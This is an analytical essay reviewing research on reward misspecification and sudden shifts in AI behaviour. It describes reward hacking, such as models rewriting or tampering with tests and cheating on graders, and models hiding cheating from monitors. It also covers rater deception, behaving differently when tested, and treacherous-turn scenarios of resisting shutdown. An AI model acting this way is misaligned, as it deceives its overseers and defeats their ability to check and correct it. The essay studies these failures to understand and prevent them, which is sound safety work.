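In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a busy road, setting the level of social distancing in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards, trained networks of different sizes on each, and scored the policies by the true reward. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the task.

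| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | – |
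| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

### The cars that never merge

In one traffic task, cars from a slip road have to merge onto a highway. A simple model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent sets the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the highway never have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time.

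Suppose ten cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and an eleventh wants to join them. If merging slows all eleven to 17, the average speed is 17. If the eleventh car stops instead, the average is 200/11, or about 18.2. The two options tie when merging slows the traffic to 18.2. An agent that got better at merging would switch from stopping to merging at this tie, so better merging can't explain why the larger networks stopped.

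Stopping also seems to take little skill. For this task, Pan and colleagues chose a network with only four hidden units as their example of acceptable behaviour, and even a network that small can presumably learn to brake and stay put. If so, every network they trained could have learned to stop. Perhaps the small networks got more reward from merging, which would make the transition an indifference point, or perhaps stopping would have earned them more but training never led them to it.

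If the switch came from a tie between two strategies, proxy reward would only bend at the transition. Pan and colleagues instead describe proxy reward rising rapidly as true reward falls rapidly, which fits better with larger networks finding a strategy that smaller ones missed than with a tie. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a bend followed by a steep slope would look much like a jump across a limited number of network sizes.

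One way to settle the question would be to train a small network to copy a larger one's driving, much as Seyde and colleagues did with their simulated robots, and compare its proxy reward with that of the policy the small network learned on its own. Pan and colleagues do not report this test. If the copy earned clearly more, training had missed a better option. If the two earned about the same, the strategies were nearly tied. If the copy failed to reproduce the driving and earned less, a network of that size could not carry out the larger one's strategy.

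### How many networks stand behind a transition

Pan and colleagues list the number of trained policies they had for five of the tasks. They count as problematic 7 of the 23 policies for the highway merge with the average-speed proxy, and 6 of the 13 for the epidemic task that ignores political cost. One of the researchers sorted the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the counts leave out any that seemed ambiguous. This step could have removed any policies that fell between the two kinds of behaviour.

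If the 23 merge policies all had different sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each network would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as large as the one before. For the 13 epidemic policies, the ratio would be 1.5 to 2.2. A change between two neighbouring sizes could therefore be a true jump or a gradual change over a 50% increase in size.

The paper also doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each network size with different random seeds. This leaves more doubt about where the shift occurred and how sharp it was than about whether it occurred. If the 7 problematic merge policies were the 7 largest networks, a random shuffle would produce that ordering only about once in 245,000 tries. But if each size was trained only once, repeating the experiment could easily move the apparent threshold by a few sizes.

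### Changes without a clear threshold

Pan and colleagues also varied three other measures of ability. When they trained agents on Riverraid for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy and then fell. In a traffic task, they gave the agent finer control of its cars by rounding its chosen accelerations less coarsely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, they gave the agent better information by testing more people. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

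The traffic and epidemic results look like switches between policies that earn almost the same proxy reward. When two policies are that close, training gives the agent little incentive to learn the one people want, and a small change in its controls or sensors can change which one it learns. Neither result showed a sharp threshold, however.

The main difference between the epidemic policies is that the larger network tightens restrictions sooner than the smaller one. This keeps the load on intensive care and the average level of restrictions low, which scores well on health and the economy. The true reward also includes the political cost of imposing strict rules before many people are visibly ill.

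In the insulin task, the true reward fell without a sudden shift. The proxy measures the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost to a low-income patient, where a hospital visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, so a policy that uses 5 more units a day has to prevent about 0.43 visits a year to break even.

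The insulin and merging results may differ because the two tasks offer different kinds of options. An insulin dose can take any size, so a policy can shift gradually towards higher doses as networks grow. A car either joins the highway or doesn't, and stopping halfway is worse than either, as in the two-peak example. This is only a conjecture, because one gradual case among five is too few to test it.

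In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents, but not all, discovered a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running. The bug was there for every agent, so luck in training probably decided which ones exploited it.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 attempts per policy and found that true reward could fall even when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was measured only in situations that the current policy reaches, and a policy that parks its cars on the slip road reaches different ones. Comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted network was not a reliable warning either. Each of the three detectors with reported scores fell below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

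### Computing the fall exactly

Karwowski and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of training by using problems small enough to solve by computer: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a grid with a cliff, branching trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They computed the best policy for each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, where higher pressure corresponds to a lower temperature.

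In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose with pressure and then fell. The cases are not independent, because each group of ten proxies shares a problem and a true reward. The figure also depends on how the researchers chose the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed reward would fail. It includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. Falls were larger for proxies further from the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to future rewards, but the number of states made no significant difference.

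Their explanation uses the set of allowed occupancy measures, whose corners are deterministic policies. Steepest ascent starts inside this set and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. It moves in a straight line until it hits a face of the set, then slides along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. It continues this way from face to face until no move raises the proxy further.

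The carpenter's plans have the same geometry in two dimensions. Suppose a table is worth 1 to customers and a stool 0.1, and the carpenter is paid 1 for a table and c for a stool. Pay is the proxy, and value to customers is the true reward. The carpenter starts by making one stool and half a table a week, worth 0.6 to customers, and changes the plan in the direction that raises pay fastest.

| Pay for a stool | Plan when the planks run out | Value to customers | Final plan | Final pay | Final value to customers |
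|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.32 stools, 1.56 tables | 1.69 | 2 tables | 2 | 2 |
| 0.34 | 1.36 stools, 1.55 tables | 1.68 | 3 stools, 1 table | 2.02 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 stools, 1.5 tables | 1.65 | 3 stools, 1 table | 2.5 | 1.3 |

With pay of 0.30 or 0.34 for a stool, the paths are almost identical until the planks run out. After that, the carpenter can only trade tables for stools or the reverse. The tie comes at a pay of 1/3, which lies between the two values, so the paths turn in opposite directions. They end at plans with nearly the same pay but very different value to customers. For the same reason, policies for different rewards end up at different corners in Karwowski and colleagues' problem with two states and two actions.

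On the first stretch, the true reward is certain to rise if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. On a face, it can fall only if that angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the arrow at right angles to the face, and even then it doesn't always fall. With pay of 0.30, the rewards are 11 degrees apart and the proxy is less than 2 degrees from the arrow for planks, but the customers still gain because both rewards favour tables over stools along that edge.

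Karwowski and colleagues also prove that each stretch raises the proxy by less per unit of distance than the one before. The last stretches can therefore lower the true reward a lot while raising the proxy only slightly. With pay of 0.34, sliding along the plank limit adds 0.011 to the carpenter's pay and reduces the value to customers by 0.38.

This suggests stopping training early. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, stopping once the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow guarantees that the true reward never falls. If the carpenter knew the actual angle, the rule would stop both paths where the planks run out, which would save 0.38 when pay is 0.34 but lose 0.31 when pay is 0.30. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

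For any one proxy, the policy changes gradually as the pressure rises, because the temperature is above zero. It jumps when the proxy changes and the pressure is at its maximum, as it does for the carpenter at a pay of 1/3. This is the clearest demonstration of an indifference point in a sequential problem, but it involves no learning by trial, so it can't show how quickly a trained agent would switch to the other corner.

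### A slightly different safety reward

Xu ran the most direct test on a large language model, training three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. Training used separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. The first two versions were trained on the same data and differed only by a slight change to the safety reward. The third had the same rewards as the first, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes substantially shifted scores on safety and human-value tests that differed from the training data.

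Xu presents this as evidence that a small change in reward can change a policy a lot. However, the theory concerns the ratio between the two changes, and the paper doesn't measure how much the safety reward changed. Two reward models can seem similar and still rank many responses differently. The effect of removing prompts is also harder to interpret, because it changes which situations the model trains on as well as the balance between rewards.

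The paper also doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so readers can't tell how far two versions with identical rewards and data would have differed. Xu says a second training program gave similar learning curves and final performance, which suggests the results were not wildly unstable, but gives no figures for this comparison.

Training included a penalty for departing from the starting model, with a weight of 0.001. Any such penalty makes the optimal policy change continuously with the rewards, so the shift can't be a strict jump in that policy, though it could still be very steep. At that weight, a response with starting odds of one in a million reaches even odds at a reward advantage of 0.014, which is small if the rewards are on a scale of about 1. Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum, since it made a single pass over the data.

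Xu's remaining cases reinterpret other groups' results, and in most of them the change was not small:

- When training rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for passing coding tests, without checking for tampering, the share of attempts at cheating grew to nearly 80% as training went on. A stricter grader led to an honest policy.
- In a follow-up, the reward also penalized written reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model still cheated, but the monitor almost never caught it. Xu calls this an abrupt shift and acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown.
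- After training for correct mathematical answers, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 14% to 28% correct, while the share of answers that met every instruction about format and style fell from 16% to 10%.
- A penalty of 0.0003 for each token above or below a requested length taught a model to control the length of its reasoning. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

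The third case can be explained without a tie, because its reward left out the instructions altogether. Xu acknowledges that the theory has not yet been tested systematically.

### When cheating takes over

Several teams have since plotted how often language models reward hack as training proceeds. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without doing the task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward is easy to check. The model must combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can solve the problem, change the target, or rewrite the test to accept any answer. Training rewards passing the test, and the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original problem correctly.

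Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then prepared the other models by having them imitate 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. In the models that then adopted cheating, it started near zero and took hold within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It peaked at 80% to 90% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The curves are steep slopes, but the researchers smoothed them with a rolling average, which would also turn a sudden step into a slope, so the actual change could have been sharper.

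In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of imitated solutions at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. The rise came earlier when a larger share cheated.

| Model, each with 3 billion parameters | Cheating after training, 5% of examples cheat | Cheating after training, 10% or 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | About 19% | 45% to 52% |
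| Qwen2.5-Coder | About 40% | 45% to 52% |

The delivery robot's learning formula predicts this kind of sensitivity without any tie. If a given amount of training raised the shortcut's share from 1% to 50%, the same amount would raise a starting share of 5% to nearly 99%, but a starting share of 0.5% to only about 1.1%. The formula doesn't explain why two of the models levelled off at about half or less, because it predicts that every share will rise towards 100%.

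Cheating had no clear relationship with model size. After imitating the first set of solutions, two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters cheated less than 20% of the time, and two with 7 and 8 billion cheated most of the time. But Llama-3.1, which also has 8 billion parameters, hardly cheated. The models also differ in their earlier training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

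The overall cheating rate can also hide differences between problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning alone, cheated 60.0% of the time when it sampled its words at a temperature of 1, and 60.7% at a temperature of zero, where it always chose the most likely word. If it had been 60% likely to cheat on every problem, the rate at temperature zero should have been much closer to 100%. The model probably cheats almost always on some problems and almost never on others, so the 60% would be an average over many separate choices. This is an inference from two numbers, and picking the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the most likely kind of answer.

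### Strategies that fail, then return

Cheating doesn't always rise steadily. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) follows models that learn to write code and can overwrite the tests that score them. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrite the tests, but their code can't pass the new ones. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly try to solve the problems properly, with limited success on the harder ones. From about step 25, they go back to rewriting tests, using a different method that earns the reward.

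In the delivery robot example, the shortcut at first succeeds too rarely to be worth taking, so training moves the robot away from it. The shortcut's chance of success, p, then rises while the robot mostly uses the other route. The paper suggests that attempting honest solutions taught the models what a test can accept, which would make the second method better than the first. The return could have happened because p rose past an indifference point, or because the models were late to discover a method that would have worked from the start. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by making an earlier version of the model use the new method and measuring how often it succeeds.

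### Predicting the moment of the switch

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs, which give the best evidence of how much repeated runs differ. They trained two sizes of the same model, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. In one version of the task, the model can write its own test function, and the grader accepts a pass on that function. In the other, the prompt shows a few example tests, and the model can earn the reward by returning the expected answers for just those examples.

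They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat. This measures when the change happens but not how long it takes. A run whose cheating rate climbs from 5% to 95% in two steps can have the same onset as one that takes two hundred.

The onset moved when they changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, even with the same starting model. It came earlier with more attempts per problem, probably because the model was more likely to find a cheat that training could then reinforce. It also came earlier when training started with easy problems. A model that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset earlier, so the starting share of cheating alone is a poor predictor of the onset when other parts of training also differ.

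Chance accounted for a large part of the variation. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training set-ups ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Comparing just two runs, such as one before and one after a change in reward, would usually be even less reliable.

They then built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the target model. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct answer, a cheat and any other outcome. After each simulated step, it shifts the log odds according to which answers earned more reward than the rest. A successful cheat on one problem can also raise the odds of cheating on others, much as each robot on the snowy shortcut made it more attractive to the next.

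Using data from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset of cheating in the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of the five real runs. It also ranked the eight set-ups by onset more accurately. Its rules contain no threshold, and the odds move in modest steps, yet cheating goes from rare to dominant in its simulations, as it does in the real runs. So gradual reinforcement is enough to explain these switches, at least for two sizes of one model and two ways to cheat. A tie could still explain switches in other settings.

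Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. The reward and the ways to cheat were the same, so the model's behaviour at a given step depended heavily on the order in which it had seen the problems.

### Raising an incentive in small steps

These experiments vary the data, recipe or length of training. None raises the payoff for one kind of behaviour in small steps and records how often a language model chooses it, which would be the most direct test for an indifference point.

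Deng and colleagues' set-up could support such an experiment. Their reward gives 3 points for passing the tests, whether or not the model cheats. An experimenter could keep 3 points for an honest solution and raise the reward for cheating from 0 to 3 points in twenty steps. Five runs at each step would make 100 runs. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs used about 9,000 GPU hours, or about 28 hours each, so the experiment would need roughly 2,800 GPU hours.

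The experimenter would also have to run the model repeatedly on each problem because, as with the fleet of robots, pooling the results would hide the jumps. If the model solves a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt is worth 3s on average, and a cheat that always works is worth x. A maximizer should switch to cheating at x = 3s. If s is spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 across the problems, the overall share of cheating rises in a straight line from zero at x = 0.6 to 100% at x = 2.4, even though the model switches abruptly on each problem.

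## Does a sudden change in AI behaviour need a sudden gain in ability?

A language model that rewrites its own tests does limited harm, and its developers can usually find out. Writers on AI risk worry more about a system that stops behaving well once nobody can correct it. Two such scenarios are the treacherous turn, which needs only a threshold, and the sharp left turn, which as originally described involves a leap in ability.

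### The treacherous turn and the sharp left turn

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, which he described in 2014, the system has its own goals from the start, and cooperating serves them only while it is weak. Its ability can rise smoothly throughout. According to LessWrong, one reason it stops cooperating is that it gains from appearing friendly only until it can stop its operators from switching it off or changing its goals.

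Soares predicts a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team to build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. As its abilities "leap forward", he expects its good behaviour to prove shallow and not carry over to the new situations.

Soares thinks that abilities and goals generalize differently. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all lead a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable leads its goals towards what the designers want. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped people do so. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt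 having many descendants as their goal, and they invented condoms.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it, to avoid stripping the landscape and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI still thinks accurately, but it no longer accepts being shut down. Soares adds that this doesn't require an AI that repeatedly improves itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

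The scenario combines three claims that could be true separately: abilities generalize to many fields, the methods that controlled weaker systems stop working, and people either notice too late or can't find a fix in time. The danger would be greater if the abilities also arrived in one step, but a gradual rise could produce the same failure. The two turns could also happen in sequence. In a simple version on LessWrong, an AI first becomes general, which breaks the safety measures, and later becomes strong enough to take over.

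### Was there a leap in human evolution?

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope disputes the evolutionary analogy, arguing that human abilities took off for a reason specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes carry information forward. Culture removed this limit by letting people pass on what they learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

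AI developers don't discard this much learning. They put most of their computing power into one large model, so there is no comparable reserve to release. Pope also argues that ancestral brains improved continuously, and that this is the better guide to how AI abilities will grow with scale.

He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do much of the research on AI or collect their own training data. But he expects it to be less abrupt than the human take-off, with more room for experiments, and he expects most alignment methods to keep working.

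Others reply that humans did more than pass on knowledge. People also judge which ideas make sense, drop the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI that could do this in every field might quickly create situations that its training never covered. Optimists answer that preferences apply to more situations than skills do, because someone who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still object to making one.

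Pope's argument is strong against the claim that AI abilities must jump because human abilities did, but much weaker against the treacherous turn, which can happen even if abilities grow smoothly.

### Abrupt deception from smooth progress

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers on the reward misspecification study, works through an example in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*. He considers systems that learn from human ratings, and defines deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor instead of doing the task, because that earns as much reward or more. This definition doesn't depend on what the system intends.

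Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a blatantly deceptive one gets 1 if somebody does. If deception succeeds with probability s, its expected rating is

6.5s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 5.5s

The expected payoff from deception equals the 6 from not deceiving when the chance of success, s, is 5/5.5, or about 91%. A maximizer therefore never deceives at 90%, where deception is worth 5.95, but always does at 92%, where it is worth 6.06. The arithmetic is the same as for the delivery robot. Steinhardt concludes that models might not be overtly deceptive until they are very good at it.

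He also describes a real case in which one method overtook another. When small language models were asked to write out their reasoning before answering, they did worse, because the written reasoning introduced mistakes. Very large models did better. Prompt writers switched to the new method once it gave better results.

The argument from smooth progress to abrupt behaviour makes four assumptions:

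- the system comes close to maximizing its expected payoff
- its goal stays the same while its ability grows
- growing ability carries the payoffs past a tie
- the thresholds of many situations lie close together.

### How close to a maximizer?

Steinhardt's *ML systems will have weird failure modes* examines a thought experiment that treats an AI system as an ideal optimizer. Some of his scepticism about it is still justified, because an ideal optimizer is a poor description of how neural networks work. In training, networks change their choices for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and developers often penalize departures from a starting model.

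The system only has to be close to optimal for its behaviour to change suddenly. If it follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1 rating points, its rate of deception goes from 10% to 90% as s rises from 0.87 to 0.95. With a temperature of 0.01, the same change happens between 0.905 and 0.913. Anyone who tests a new version only after s has improved by a few hundredths would see the second case as a jump.

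Steinhardt expects training to push systems in this direction. People write with plans in mind, so a program that predicts their text does better if it can represent plans. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then extends the model's horizon from the next token to a whole reply. Both effects make it plausible that systems will choose actions for their consequences more often. But the argument also needs a number for how low the effective temperature will be, and these effects don't provide one.

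### Does the goal stay fixed?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that, for a system with limited resources, learning to have human values is much easier than learning to fake them, since lies soon become complicated to maintain. On this view, a system with bad aims would reveal them before it became good at hiding them, which some people call a sordid stumble.

With Steinhardt's ratings, a maximizer that judges its own ability correctly doesn't try until it would succeed at least 91% of the time, so it gets caught in at most 9% of its attempts. An overconfident system that believes it will succeed 92% of the time, but really succeeds 80% of the time, gets caught in 20% of them. Goertzel's early warning therefore depends partly on systems overestimating their own ability.

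Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that an AI system may come to understand the objective its developers are training it on, and learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. Such a system has a reason to score well whatever its goal is, because a good score could protect that goal from change. This applies only once the system has a lasting goal and understands its situation. Until then, training keeps reshaping whatever goal it has.

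If the agent's goal changes along the way, its behaviour can still jump, because its payoffs change too and can cross the threshold where its best choice switches. But tests of the earlier version would be little help in finding the later version's threshold. The dispute depends on unsettled questions listed on LessWrong, including how common deception is, how complex human values are, and whether robust ability is easier to train than robust alignment.

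### Does ability favour the bad option?

Better systems also give better honest answers. Suppose the rating for an honest answer rises from 6 to 6.4 while s rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The threshold for s then rises to 5.4/5.5, or about 0.98, which the system never reaches. If honest answers were rated 6.5, deception would never have a higher expected rating. The people who check the answers can also get better at it, which holds s down.

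But Steinhardt also lists developments that favour deception. A model learns about human raters' blind spots from their feedback. Long conversations let it adapt to one person's beliefs and fears. A system that can act on the internet could create fake accounts, post an answer under them and cite it as outside evidence. Honest work gains least on questions the rater can't judge, so the payoff from deception is most likely to overtake the payoff from honesty there.

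The penalty for getting caught matters as much as the chance of it. If a deceptive answer gets a rating of f when somebody notices the deception, the threshold is (6 − f)/(6.5 − f).

| Rating when caught | Success rate at which deception starts to pay | Share caught at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| −4 | 95% | 5% |
| −44 | 99% | 1% |

Harsher penalties delay deception, but when deception does appear, it is harder to catch. The top rows correspond to the shutdown version of the treacherous turn. As a system becomes able to resist correction, it loses less if it is caught, so deception becomes its best choice at a lower level of skill. It can switch to deceiving without getting any better at it.

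### Do the thresholds lie close together?

Steinhardt points out that the success rate s varies from one input to the next, so deception would appear first on the inputs where it succeeds most often. If the success rates are spread evenly within five percentage points of their average, the share of deceptive answers rises from zero to 100% as the average rises from 0.86 to 0.96. The fleet of delivery robots changed gradually for the same reason.

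Developers see the climb over about five releases if each new model raises the average by two points, but they may see only its start and end if one model raises the average by ten.

Averaging also needs many separate decisions. A chatbot answers millions of questions, so a rise in deception among its answers would show up early. An attempt to resist shutdown might be a single decision, or one that many copies of the same model make on the same evidence. In those cases, the spread of thresholds does little to prevent a sudden change. The case for a sudden change is therefore weakest for everyday deception and strongest for the acts that worry Bostrom.

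### Limiting the optimization

If a system is dangerous because it maximizes the wrong thing well, developers could make it maximize less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when this is necessary. They call an objective consequentialist if it rewards outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulated tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a blackout.

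In their model, the designers fix a proxy reward in advance, and the agent then learns its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. They compare two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that skilfully maximizes an arbitrary reward is much worse. A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold V that lies between the two. They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy carries at least this much information about the true reward:

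bits ≥ (1/a) × [V log(V/w) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − w))]

The logarithms are to base 2. The number w is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

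With V = 0.5, w = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one. The bound becomes prohibitively large if safe outcomes are extremely rare among all conceivable ones, as working programs are among random strings of characters.

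The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one teaches the agent nothing about the others. This is doubtful, since people who dislike one blackout dislike the next. The proof also assumes, again doubtfully, that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues don't settle what happens under other kinds of generalization. They also note that the theory doesn't cover designers who keep correcting the proxy, and that many AI systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximize anything.

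Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalized for moving away from a harmless starting policy. Optimization pressure, λ, is the weight on the proxy relative to that penalty. However little information the proxy carries, some choice of proxy and of λ above zero does better than the harmless policy, provided that the equally promising starting policies are not always equally good.

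The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that λ or show how quickly results fall beyond it. As a small example, suppose an agent can do nothing, help, or exploit a flaw. Doing nothing has proxy and true rewards of 0, helping has proxy and true rewards of 1, and exploiting has a proxy reward of 1.5 but a true reward of −1. The starting policy does nothing half the time, helps almost half the time, and exploits the flaw one time in a million.

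| Optimization pressure λ | Share of exploiting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.92 |
| 26 | 47% | 0.06 |
| 30 | 87% | −0.73 |
| 35 | 99% | −0.98 |

The true reward falls gradually, and a wide range of λ gives good results. An exact maximizer, with no penalty, would always exploit the flaw. Limiting optimization pressure therefore works here, but it also limits what the system can achieve, and the designers would have to notice when the true reward starts to fall without knowing that reward exactly.

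### Warning signs below the threshold

Below its threshold, a pure maximizer gives no more sign of an approaching switch than the delivery robot did. With Steinhardt's ratings, a system at s = 0.90 answers honestly every time, just as a system that would never deceive anyone does. Clean tests of a weaker system therefore can't show whether it has good aims or just hasn't reached its threshold. Evaluators who put the chance of bad aims at 10% before testing should still put it at 10% after a thousand clean tests.

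A softmax policy is more revealing because it sometimes takes an alternative before that alternative becomes the better choice. If the alternative's payoff is lower by three times the temperature, the policy takes it 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, of the time. Evaluators who run the system repeatedly in the same situation should soon see it.

| How much worse the alternative is | How often the policy takes it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
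|---|---|---|
| 3 temperatures | 4.7% | 62 |
| 5 temperatures | 0.7% | 450 |
| 7 temperatures | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| 10 temperatures | 0.005% | 66,000 |
| 15 temperatures | 0.00003% | 9.8 million |

A clean record is then strong evidence if the threshold is near. 100 clean runs should lower the evaluators' 10% estimate to below 0.1% if the threshold is three temperatures away, but should hardly change it if the threshold is ten temperatures away.

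Evaluators can also use the rates to predict where the switch will come. Steinhardt's system with a temperature of 0.1 deceives in 0.25% of runs when s is 0.80 and in 3.7% when s is 0.85. As with the robot, the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line, which evaluators can extend to even odds at s = 0.91. With 4,000 runs at the first level and 300 at the second, their estimate would typically be off by about 0.014. They would also need to measure s, for instance by instructing the system to deceive and counting its successes, but this gives a misleading figure if the system hides its ability.

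The method can fail when the stakes are high. If failure carries a large penalty for the system, the alternative's expected payoff may be lower by dozens of times the temperature until shortly before it becomes the better choice, and no practical number of runs will show it. The method can also fail if a model is penalised for departing from its starting behaviour and the alternative was unlikely to begin with. Sampling at a temperature of zero hides any behaviour with less than even odds.

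Complete attempts at plans with many steps are also hard to observe. If each of twenty steps lowers the system's payoff by three times the temperature, a complete attempt is 60 temperatures worse than normal behaviour, and evaluators will never see one. If the system can turn back after the first step, they could still see that step in about one run in twenty, so counting partial attempts is much more informative.

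Tests can also differ from real use in ways that the system notices. Suppose its deception would succeed 95% of the time in real use but always be caught in a test. Deception is then the better choice only if the system thinks the chance that it is being tested is below about 4%. A system that can't tell tests from real use behaves well in both. As it gets better at telling them apart, it may start to deceive in real use while its test results stay clean. Evaluators would have to sample real use or make the tests indistinguishable from it.

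Extending a trend line assumes that ability will keep rising smoothly, which Soares denies. He expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and thinks this will create a false sense of security. He concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. He writes that he might change his mind if he saw systems pass important thresholds of ability without a turn, but he can't say in advance which thresholds.
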